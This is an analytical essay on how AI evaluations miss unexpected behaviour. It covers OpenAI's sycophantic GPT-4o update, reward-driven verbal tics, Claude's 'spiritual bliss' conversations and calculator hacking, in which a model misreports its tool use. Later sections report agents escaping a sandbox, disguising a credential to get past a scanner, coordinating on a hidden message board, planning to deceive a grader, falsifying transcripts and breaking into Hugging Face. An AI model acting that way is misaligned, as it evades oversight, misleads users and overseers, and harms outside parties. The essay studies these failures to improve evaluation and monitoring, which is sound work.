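Later in the text, Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations to include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Open-ended testing means examining a model without deciding beforehand which behaviour to look for, so the measure appears to require a search for unlisted behaviour.

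The Code limits this testing considerably, because Measure 3.2 belongs to the analysis of risks the company has already identified, and the testing's stated purpose is to improve understanding of "the systemic risk" in question. A company could explore freely how its model might escape human control or help with cyberattacks without ever examining behaviour unrelated to either. The Code doesn't clearly require anyone to look for such behaviour. If testers did come across it, it could still enter the process, because companies must consider relevant information about a model when they compile their list of risks.

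Little public evidence shows how companies have carried out the provision. METR (2025) published a template framework based on the Code, which includes a line on using open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviours, but this does not show that any company does the testing. OpenAI's announcement of its governance framework lists the risks it covers but doesn't mention open-ended testing.

The Future of Life Institute compared the Code with the frameworks that five companies had published by autumn 2025, and looked at how each framework dealt with unknown risks. It found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

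| Company | Provision for unknown risks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No set procedure for finding new kinds of risk before release, though the company runs adversarial tests and bug bounties |
| OpenAI | Adversarial tests and bug bounties |
| Google DeepMind | A commitment to keep assessing whether other areas pose severe risks |
| Meta | Workshops with experts, and new assessments if these identify new threats |
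| xAI | No specific procedure, but an emphasis on realistic test environments |

The comparison covers what the companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it committed to in its framework. Meta's workshops come closest to a defined procedure for extending the list, but they depend on what experts can imagine. Open-ended testing starts from what the model does, as do bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Bounties can uncover surprises, but a company that pays only for certain kinds of flaw will mostly hear about those.

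The best evidence would be in the reports that signatories must send to the AI Office before putting a model on the market. The public may see only a summary, which signatories have to publish only if it is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

These reports must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let readers at the AI Office see behaviour that the company's scores don't capture, but five can easily miss uncommon behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 10% of runs, five random samples have a 41% chance of containing it, and if it occurs in 1%, the chance is about 5%. A reader would need roughly 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer behaviour. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the Code also requires companies to hand over any trajectories that materially inform the understanding of a risk, but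 the company has to notice those trajectories first.

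## Behaviour that people noticed and no metric tracked

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers noticed something was wrong with an update to ChatGPT. OpenAI released it anyway because its measured results were good. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

### The GPT-4o update

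The update changed GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training makes a model more likely to give responses that reward signals rate highly. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

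OpenAI reviewed the model in four main ways before releasing it.

| Review | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers felt that it was "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | No problem reported |
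| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but few covered ordinary conversations. OpenAI used its hallucination and deception evaluations more to track progress than to block releases, and it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy.

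The user trial was a poor substitute because OpenAI judged it partly by the same kind of clicks that it had just added to the training. A model trained to win users' approval tends to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then had to choose between the scores and the testers' doubts. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

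A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the update was too sycophantic, and that managers approved it because users in the trial came back more often. It also reports that the restored version had sycophancy problems of its own. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. In both accounts, staff had doubts and user data outweighed them, but they differ on whether staff had named sycophancy as the problem. The testers' notes might settle the question, but OpenAI's account doesn't include them.

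They also suggest different motives. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) rejects the suspicion that OpenAI wanted a more flattering model, and blames an error in training and evaluation. He writes that the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies are not thinking about user retention. That could be true even if managers cared a great deal about retention, as the investigation reports.

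### A known problem that the release process missed

OpenAI had already ruled out this behaviour in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave. The version that OpenAI (2025) issued on 11 April, two weeks before the update, had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under that section, the facts in an answer should not change with the user's opinion, and a user who asks for criticism should get some. One example is a haiku about hotel-room fast food that ignores the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. A reply that praises the poem without mentioning this counts as a violation.

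Researchers had been measuring sycophancy in language models since 2022, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced in February that the company had begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well models followed each principle in the document. If that collection covered every principle, OpenAI had some prompts for sycophancy two months before the update. OpenAI had also not made its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, part of its release process. Anthropic, by contrast, gave sycophancy its own section in the Claude 4 system card, published in May 2025.

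Sycophancy was therefore missing only from the checks that decided the launch. An existing test might still have missed part of the problem, since a test of whether a model changes a factual answer to please the user would not necessarily detect a model that encourages someone's anger. But it would have given OpenAI a name and a score for the testers' vague unease, which it could have weighed against the user trial.

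### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

OpenAI has since measured more of this kind of behaviour. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, it introduced evaluations of emotional reliance and mental health for an October 2025 model update. The 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant describes long conversations with simulated users, in which OpenAI checks every reply for violations, not just the last. The model did somewhat worse than before on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

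Zvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's measures of mental health and emotional matters cover only whether the model broke a policy. A reply can flatter a user without breaking a policy, so a model could score well and still show the milder forms of sycophancy that users complained about in April 2025.

There is also evidence that behaviour can now stop a release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". This was one of several precautions for a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, so it probably has little to do with personality. The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, is a clearer case. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a planned October launch after internal tests in which the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks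 it was authorised to do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less "lazy" on difficult tasks, so OpenAI gave up a real improvement by holding it back.

That decision is consistent with the part of the promise about treating behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI acts on qualitative signals, because the company's own tests had found the faults. Direct evidence would be OpenAI stopping the launch of a model with good scores because its testers had doubts, and none of these cases clearly shows that. Employees noticed an odd habit in GPT-5.5 during testing, and OpenAI released the model with an added instruction to suppress it.

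### Goblins in GPT-5-series answers

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors to at least November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

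OpenAI did not find this alarming. A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common, which can still be rare, and a single "little goblin" doesn't make an answer worse. Grading answers one at a time would have given no reason to mark any of them down, because the fault is only visible when the same creature recurs across many answers.

With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase in mentions of goblins, and OpenAI looked for the cause. It found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

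The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which accounts for some of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. Without OpenAI knowing, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had given higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

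The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI's explanation is that a style learned in one setting can spread to others, especially when the company reuses a model's outputs as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's training data found many references to goblins and gremlins. The evidence for the faulty reward is strong, but the account of how the habit spread, though plausible, is less certain because OpenAI does not report training a comparable model without the reward.

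OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed this as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The remedy was an instruction never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", which is reproduced in Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* (2026).

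After people noticed the goblins, OpenAI plotted how common the two words were in ChatGPT's traffic from one model to the next. It says the investigation also produced new tools for auditing behaviour. It does not describe a test for creature words that later models must pass, and such a test would be of little use against a different verbal tic. Even for this one, counting words took some human judgement, because OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

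The habit did not show up in standard safety scores. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-5.4 Thinking on evaluations for disallowed content such as harassment, hate and violence.

### "Spiritual bliss" in conversations between copies of Claude

For the system card of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or empty messages standing for silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations tend to reach from different starting points.

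In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish describe how they came across the pattern. Both had seen similar exchanges online and assumed that these took special prompting. Fish found the pattern when he spent "one surreal night" reading transcripts of open-ended conversations he had set up for a study of the model. Bowman found it in separate experiments designed to bring out surprising behaviour. He had also tried to reproduce another kind of exchange that people had posted online, full of prophecies about the end of the world, but got almost none of it.

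Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, an average of about 96 times per conversation, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5%. These counts show that the pattern was widespread, but a single conversation can distort an average. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses came from one conversation, and only 16.5% of the conversations contained it at all.

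How often the pattern appears also depends on the set-up. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual stage. In Anthropic's automated safety evaluations, where the model had a task or role, about 13% of interactions reached that stage within 50 turns. Anthropic does not explain how it decided that an interaction had reached it.

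The safety evaluations show why the behaviour is hard to score. In one, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by planning a criminal network with encrypted payments and hidden drop points. Much later, it was writing that "the gateless gate stands open". A grader who read only the end would find nothing harmful, although the early turns clearly were. If a model drifts off the task before doing anything wrong, the rest of the run provides little evidence of how it would have handled the task.

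Anthropic's system card states that the pattern emerged without intentional training, and offers no cause. In the interview, Bowman favoured an explanation by the blogger Scott Alexander, that training gives the model a slight tendency towards warmth and curiosity, and two copies amplify it by responding to each other. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, pointed out that a tendency that keeps reinforcing itself should make the conversations more and more manic, but they eventually become calm and almost empty. Fish agreed that there seemed to be distinct phases, and said he would not have guessed that this tendency would dominate all others. Comparing Claude models does not help much to identify the cause, because they differ in too many aspects of their training.

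Anthropic later seems to have started measuring the pattern regularly. hugobowne's *Section 5*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a reduction in a spiritual measure among the results of the company's automated behavioural audit. The audit compared the model with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which requires scoring all three in the same way. A lower score is not obviously an improvement, because Anthropic first reported the pattern in a chapter on Claude's possible welfare, where Claude, shown the transcripts, described such states as joyous.

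### When testers' impressions should overrule metrics

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, considers the company's biggest mistake to be overruling its testers on the basis of automated evaluations and user trials. One reason to agree is that metrics cover only what somebody thought to measure, and hands-on testing was the only one of the four reviews that gave any warning. A false alarm would also have done little harm, since it would have delayed a personality update by a few days, while a bad update could reach the 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week.

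But the testers' warning was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI says some of them were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Lambert points out that odd models are common in AI development and hard to diagnose. He estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them positive. People outside the company also hear mostly about the doubts that proved right.

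Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, and 5 have a serious behavioural fault. Its testers feel uneasy about 4 of the faulty updates and 19 of the 95 sound ones. If every doubt blocks a release, the company stops 4 bad updates and 19 good ones. A real company would need to know its own numbers before giving testers a veto, and it can only learn them by recording each doubt and what happened afterwards.

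Impressions are also a poor guide to small changes in frequency. If a word goes from appearing in 1 of every 1,000 answers to 2.75, a tester who reads 200 answers will probably not see it in either version. Lambert suspects that many people at AI companies don't see what the average user sees, because they work with carefully written prompts or special model versions. And a striking conversation may be very hard to reproduce, as Bowman found with the prophecies.

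Companies can reduce some of these problems by treating hands-on testing more like an experiment. Testers could compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and save the prompts and answers that troubled them. If 9 out of 10 testers independently picked the same version as the more flattering one, the result would be unlikely to be chance, since random guessing produces a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. Other people could check the testers' judgement by reading the saved conversations. Such records would also have shown whether OpenAI's staff had identified sycophancy before the launch.

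Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists casual reports from internal users, together with the company's automated audit, under "primary behavioral evidence". The card for Claude Opus 4.8 uses the same heading. Listing the reports makes it easier for outsiders to see that Anthropic collected impressions, though casual reports are still difficult to compare between models.

A sensible rule would let a tester's doubt delay a launch until someone has tried to turn it into a test. In April 2025, writing and running that test might have taken a day or two, using prompts in which a user states a wrong opinion or asks for criticism of weak work. If there isn't time to test the doubt, the decision should depend on how much harm the behaviour could do and how precisely several testers can describe it. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals is reasonable when a chatbot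 seems to encourage people's delusions, but it would be excessive for GPT-5.5's goblins, since employees could describe them exactly and an instruction could largely suppress them while OpenAI corrected the training of later models.

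## Behaviour visible only across a whole run or a group of agents

OpenAI confirmed a model's habit of mentioning goblins by counting words across many answers, because a single answer with a goblin in it looked fine. The same problem occurs on a larger scale with agents, which can do harm through a series of ordinary-looking steps or by working with other agents. An evaluator has to choose which unit to score, such as a step, a run or an agent, and a score for one unit doesn't measure how it fits with the others.

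| Unit | What a grader can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A reply | Whether the text is correct and harmless | What the agent did with its tools |
| An action | Whether the rules allow this command | What a series of allowed commands adds up to |
| A trajectory | Whether the agent kept to the rules throughout | What it did for other agents, or with them |
| A group of agents | Whether agents communicated, shared work or overloaded a system | Effects on people and systems outside the group |

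Whole runs and groups of agents are also harder to score than single replies. A person can check a reply in seconds, but a run may cover several days of work, and a company may operate thousands of agents at once.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In spring 2026, an internal OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how limited internal use of the model revealed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

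One incident occurred while a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were for entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those. Its sandbox, an isolated computer environment, was supposed to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a weakness and submitted its results. Earlier models had failed to find a way out and had given up.

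A test that recorded only whether a model escaped the sandbox would have passed those earlier models, because it would score a failed attempt the same as no attempt. Zvi objects that a model looking for a way out is already a serious problem, whether or not it finds one.

The submission also affected other people's results. OpenAI quickly closed it, but several entrants had seen it, and six successive world records cited it. One of these came from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the contest. Opus credited the source, but its score alone would not have shown that the result built on another model's discovery.

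In a second case, the model found that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and continued. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome of the whole sequence.

The example only partly supports that lesson. The model said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner. A reviewer who read that one step would have seen the problem. The scanner missed it because it searched for a text pattern, so what a check examines can matter as much as how much of the run it covers.

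### Evaluations and monitoring built from the failures

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures. It also trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs and made sessions easier for users to inspect. It added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session when the model seems to be bypassing a restriction.

To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

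OpenAI does not say how many replays it ran or what share of the actions were caught, and a small test can't measure the miss rate precisely. If a monitor caught the serious action in all of 20 replays, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Replays also don't reproduce the original run exactly, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the model may not repeat the action the monitor is supposed to catch.

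OpenAI was also judging its own results, and its idea of low severity is open to question. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but did no damage because it timed out. An outside reviewer might have graded the command by what it would have done if it had finished.

Evaluations built from incidents test behaviour that has occurred in real use. OpenAI says that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour after deployment, though it gives no figures. But they can only test for failures that someone has already found. Zvi complains that OpenAI does not explain why its previous system caught the behaviour only after the fact, or how the new one will catch behaviour that nobody anticipated. The trajectory monitor partly addresses the second point, because it looks for attempts to bypass restrictions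 in general, not just the known cases.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July, the day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of cyberattack skills. In each task, an agent must attack a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove the attack worked.

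The published version of ExploitGym checks that the flag is correct and that the agent used the specified vulnerability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's internal grader did not make the second check. An agent could therefore pass with a flag it obtained another way.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated set up a message board on a shared internal server. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents took four hours to develop a universal cheat. According to METR, they could then have achieved a perfect score by submitting the flags.

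The agents held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to examine their transcripts for cheating. Over the next few days, they looked for ways to deceive this grader, although OpenAI was not using one. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI says all this activity brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

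The grader would have passed both an agent that solved its task properly and one that joined the break-in and submitted a cheated flag. It would have failed an agent that recognised its task as impossible and stopped. METR at least checks for cheating before it finalises the scores in its time-horizon tests. The ExploitGym scores might not have been perfect in practice, since many agents stopped abruptly on 12 July, probably before submitting anything.

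Some earlier scores may be doubtful too. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. Yet only 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had no correct answer from OpenAI's models. If the estimate is right and applies to tasks as well as programs, the models had already produced correct answers for at least 70 tasks that could not be solved as intended. The unsolved tasks also seem to have driven the incident, as they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

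### What a score for each agent leaves out

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, and these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. ExploitGym has no score for this exchange because it treats each run as a separate attempt at a task.

Measuring how often single agents misbehave would not have predicted it either. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 finds a way to contact others. An evaluator who tests 100 isolated agents has a 90% chance of seeing no such behaviour. In a run of 10,000 agents, about ten will find a way. The rate stays at 0.1% if the rest can't see what those ten have done, but it may rise to almost any level if the first one leaves a message that the others can read.

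Similarly, in the attack on Hugging Face, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way in, and participation then rose to over 90%. The models and their original instructions had not changed. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

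The agents also divided up the work. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. When METR sampled 30 trajectories at random, 9 of the agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own task to gain information for the rest. Coordinators pressured agents to volunteer for these experiments if they had little working time left or had already seen a cheated flag.

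Scoring each agent separately would misrepresent such runs. An agent that wrecked its own task while helping the others would fail, as though it lacked the skill, and one that succeeded with the others' help would pass, as though it had worked alone. METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached by itself. The average individual score could therefore fall while the group became more capable.

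METR is unsure how much the agents' cooperation helped overall. The agents never found a general way to deceive the grader they imagined, and they sometimes disrupted each other's work. A measure of group capability would have to separate useful cooperation from a large volume of messages.

### Whether a score without its context is a category error

The incident supports a broader argument that treating a score as a description of how a model behaves is a category error. Evaluators can correct faults of execution, such as a wrong answer key. But a grader that recognised flags with perfect accuracy would still have passed agents that were breaking into another company's servers, because its score shows only whether an agent produced the flag. Counting flags more precisely would not show whether the agent can be trusted. On this view, a score is meaningful only alongside the conditions of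 the test and the way the agent reached its result.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall to less than a hundredth of its original level when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's coding product. The rise from 20% to over 90% on the message board suggests that the presence of other agents also affects behaviour, so a low rate for agents tested alone would be limited reassurance.

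Part of the problem in July was how the evaluation was run. If OpenAI had used the published benchmark's second check, and the check had worked, flags obtained by cheating would have failed. The score would then have measured skill better, but an agent could still have solved its own task properly and then helped with the attack.

A stronger reply to the argument is that nobody has to rely on the score alone. OpenAI had kept the transcripts, and METR and Redwood analysed about 1,300 of them, including the agents' written reasoning, and the messages from the board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants independent investigations to answer, including whether different instances of a model colluded. Investigators can examine that question with saved records even if the original evaluation had no score for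 it.

This reply is largely right, but reading the record was hard. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading for them. The model made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had written a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

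Individual transcripts could also be misleading without the others. The researchers first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a project phase. They learned that it was an agent's name only after OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of transcripts.

METR left 75,169 of the board's entries for 7 to 13 July "uncategorized", about 7% of all entries. It classified most of the others as file fragments and placed roughly 70,000, fewer than it left uncategorized, in other categories such as questions and results. METR suspects that most of the uncategorized entries were file fragments too.

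The record was also not entirely reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although every case it found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use different logs from the ones METR received. The outside review was also limited. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR gives a formal start date of 26 June but says that virtually all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. With either start date, the review did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

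Saved records also don't prevent harm unless someone acts on them in time. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy use of the shared server caused an outage, but the leaders handling the response did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI now says such behaviour does "not always fit neatly" into traditional categories of safety or security incident.

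OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring already knowing what the agents had done, so the claim is weak evidence of how the system would handle a different kind of surprise. OpenAI is also drawing up rules under which unauthorised coordination between agents would trigger an escalation. Such a rule would have given the on-call staff in June grounds to escalate the message board before any agent attacked Hugging Face.

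## Searching real conversations for failures nobody had listed

The outside review of the Hugging Face incident began after the failure was known. OpenAI has developed two ways to search ordinary ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour that its evaluations don't yet list. One replays old conversations with a new model before its release, and the other starts from conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Calculator hacking is the only behaviour on which OpenAI has tested whether the first method can find something new.

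### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the model then told users it had searched the web. For example, if a user asked for 17% of 2,340 euros, the model might enter the calculation in the browser, get 397.80, and present the figure as something it had looked up.

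The figure is right, so a grader that checks the answer would pass it. A grader that checks whether the model used its search tool would probably pass it too. The fault appears only when someone compares the model's tool use with its response to the user.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, classifies calculator hacking as a new form of reward hacking. This implies that something in training rewarded GPT-5.1 for searching, or for seeming to search, but the paper doesn't identify the reward. It also doesn't describe how OpenAI first noticed the behaviour, which the company had already discussed publicly.

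OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported that automated monitors judged the next model, GPT-5.2, deceptive 1.6% of the time in a pre-release trial with real users, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. That overall figure combined several kinds of deception, including reward hacking and lying about tools. Calculator hacking could fall under either of these, but the 2026 paper treats it as a separate category.

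A combined figure, like an "other" entry, can hide changes in the categories it includes. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, calculator hacking rose from 11.0 to 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45.0 to 17.6. The combined rate fell from 56.0 to 52.8, which looks like a slight improvement even though calculator hacking more than tripled.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

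Deployment simulation estimates how often a new model will misbehave in ChatGPT before users get access to it. The forecast for GPT-5.4 used conversations that people had already had with GPT-5.2. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
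3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any important new kind to the list, write instructions for a judge model for each category, and freeze them. The share of replies that the judge model flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same judge model on the new model's real replies. They also audit those replies for any important kind of misbehaviour that the list had missed.

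Freezing the instructions ensures that the forecast and the later measurement use the same definition. The second audit checks whether the list is complete, because forecasts could be right for every listed category while the new model misbehaved in a way the list doesn't cover.

OpenAI's usual comparison, called Challenging Prompts, also uses real conversations, but only ones that made earlier models misbehave. It works well for checking whether old faults persist, but a random sample can reveal new faults in conversations where the older model did nothing wrong.

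Ordinary conversations also give a model few signs of a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is therefore more likely to show its usual behaviour in a simulation.

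Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team left out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as Enterprise customers, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The results provide little evidence about those uses.

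Eleven of the list's 20 categories covered harmful replies, such as hate, help with violence and encouraging emotional reliance. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty and claiming to work in the background. The judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the last reply in each conversation, and for the latter nine categories it could also read the model's reasoning.

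OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company has used insights from the method in deployment decisions. OpenAI also reports such estimates in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate that OpenAI later measured. For a measured rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, that means a forecast between about 6.7 and 15. The table compares the simulation with two forecasting methods that use fewer resources.

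| Test | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of 27 changes in harmful-content rates between models | 20 right | 16 right (Challenging Prompts) |
| The 13 of those changes that were at least 1.5-fold | 12 right | 7 right (Challenging Prompts) |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, 9 harmful-content categories | 6 | 3 (Challenging Prompts) |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, all 20 categories | 11 | 9 (GPT-5.2's rate, unchanged) |

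The last row shows the simulation's weakest result. It was not reliably better than assuming that each rate will stay the same, which takes almost no effort. Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that the simulation would do better, but they report that the data gave this hypothesis no support.

They point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was more accurate than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before release which categories those will be, so an evaluator can't use this result to decide when to trust the simulation.

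The team made some of its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the launch, and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the results couldn't have influenced the revision. The team later found an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts. Correcting it weakened the evidence that the simulation was better, from *p* = 0.006 to *p* = 0.047, and the team no longer treats that comparison as confirmed.

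Rates also drift while a model is in use. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did from one model to the next. Users' requests may have shifted, and OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a long period and now suspect that using only the most recent ones would have worked better.

### The miss on calculator hacking

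The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and OpenAI later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast, off by a factor of about three. Anyone who compared 1.7 with 11.0 before the launch would have thought that calculator hacking had mostly disappeared in GPT-5.4.

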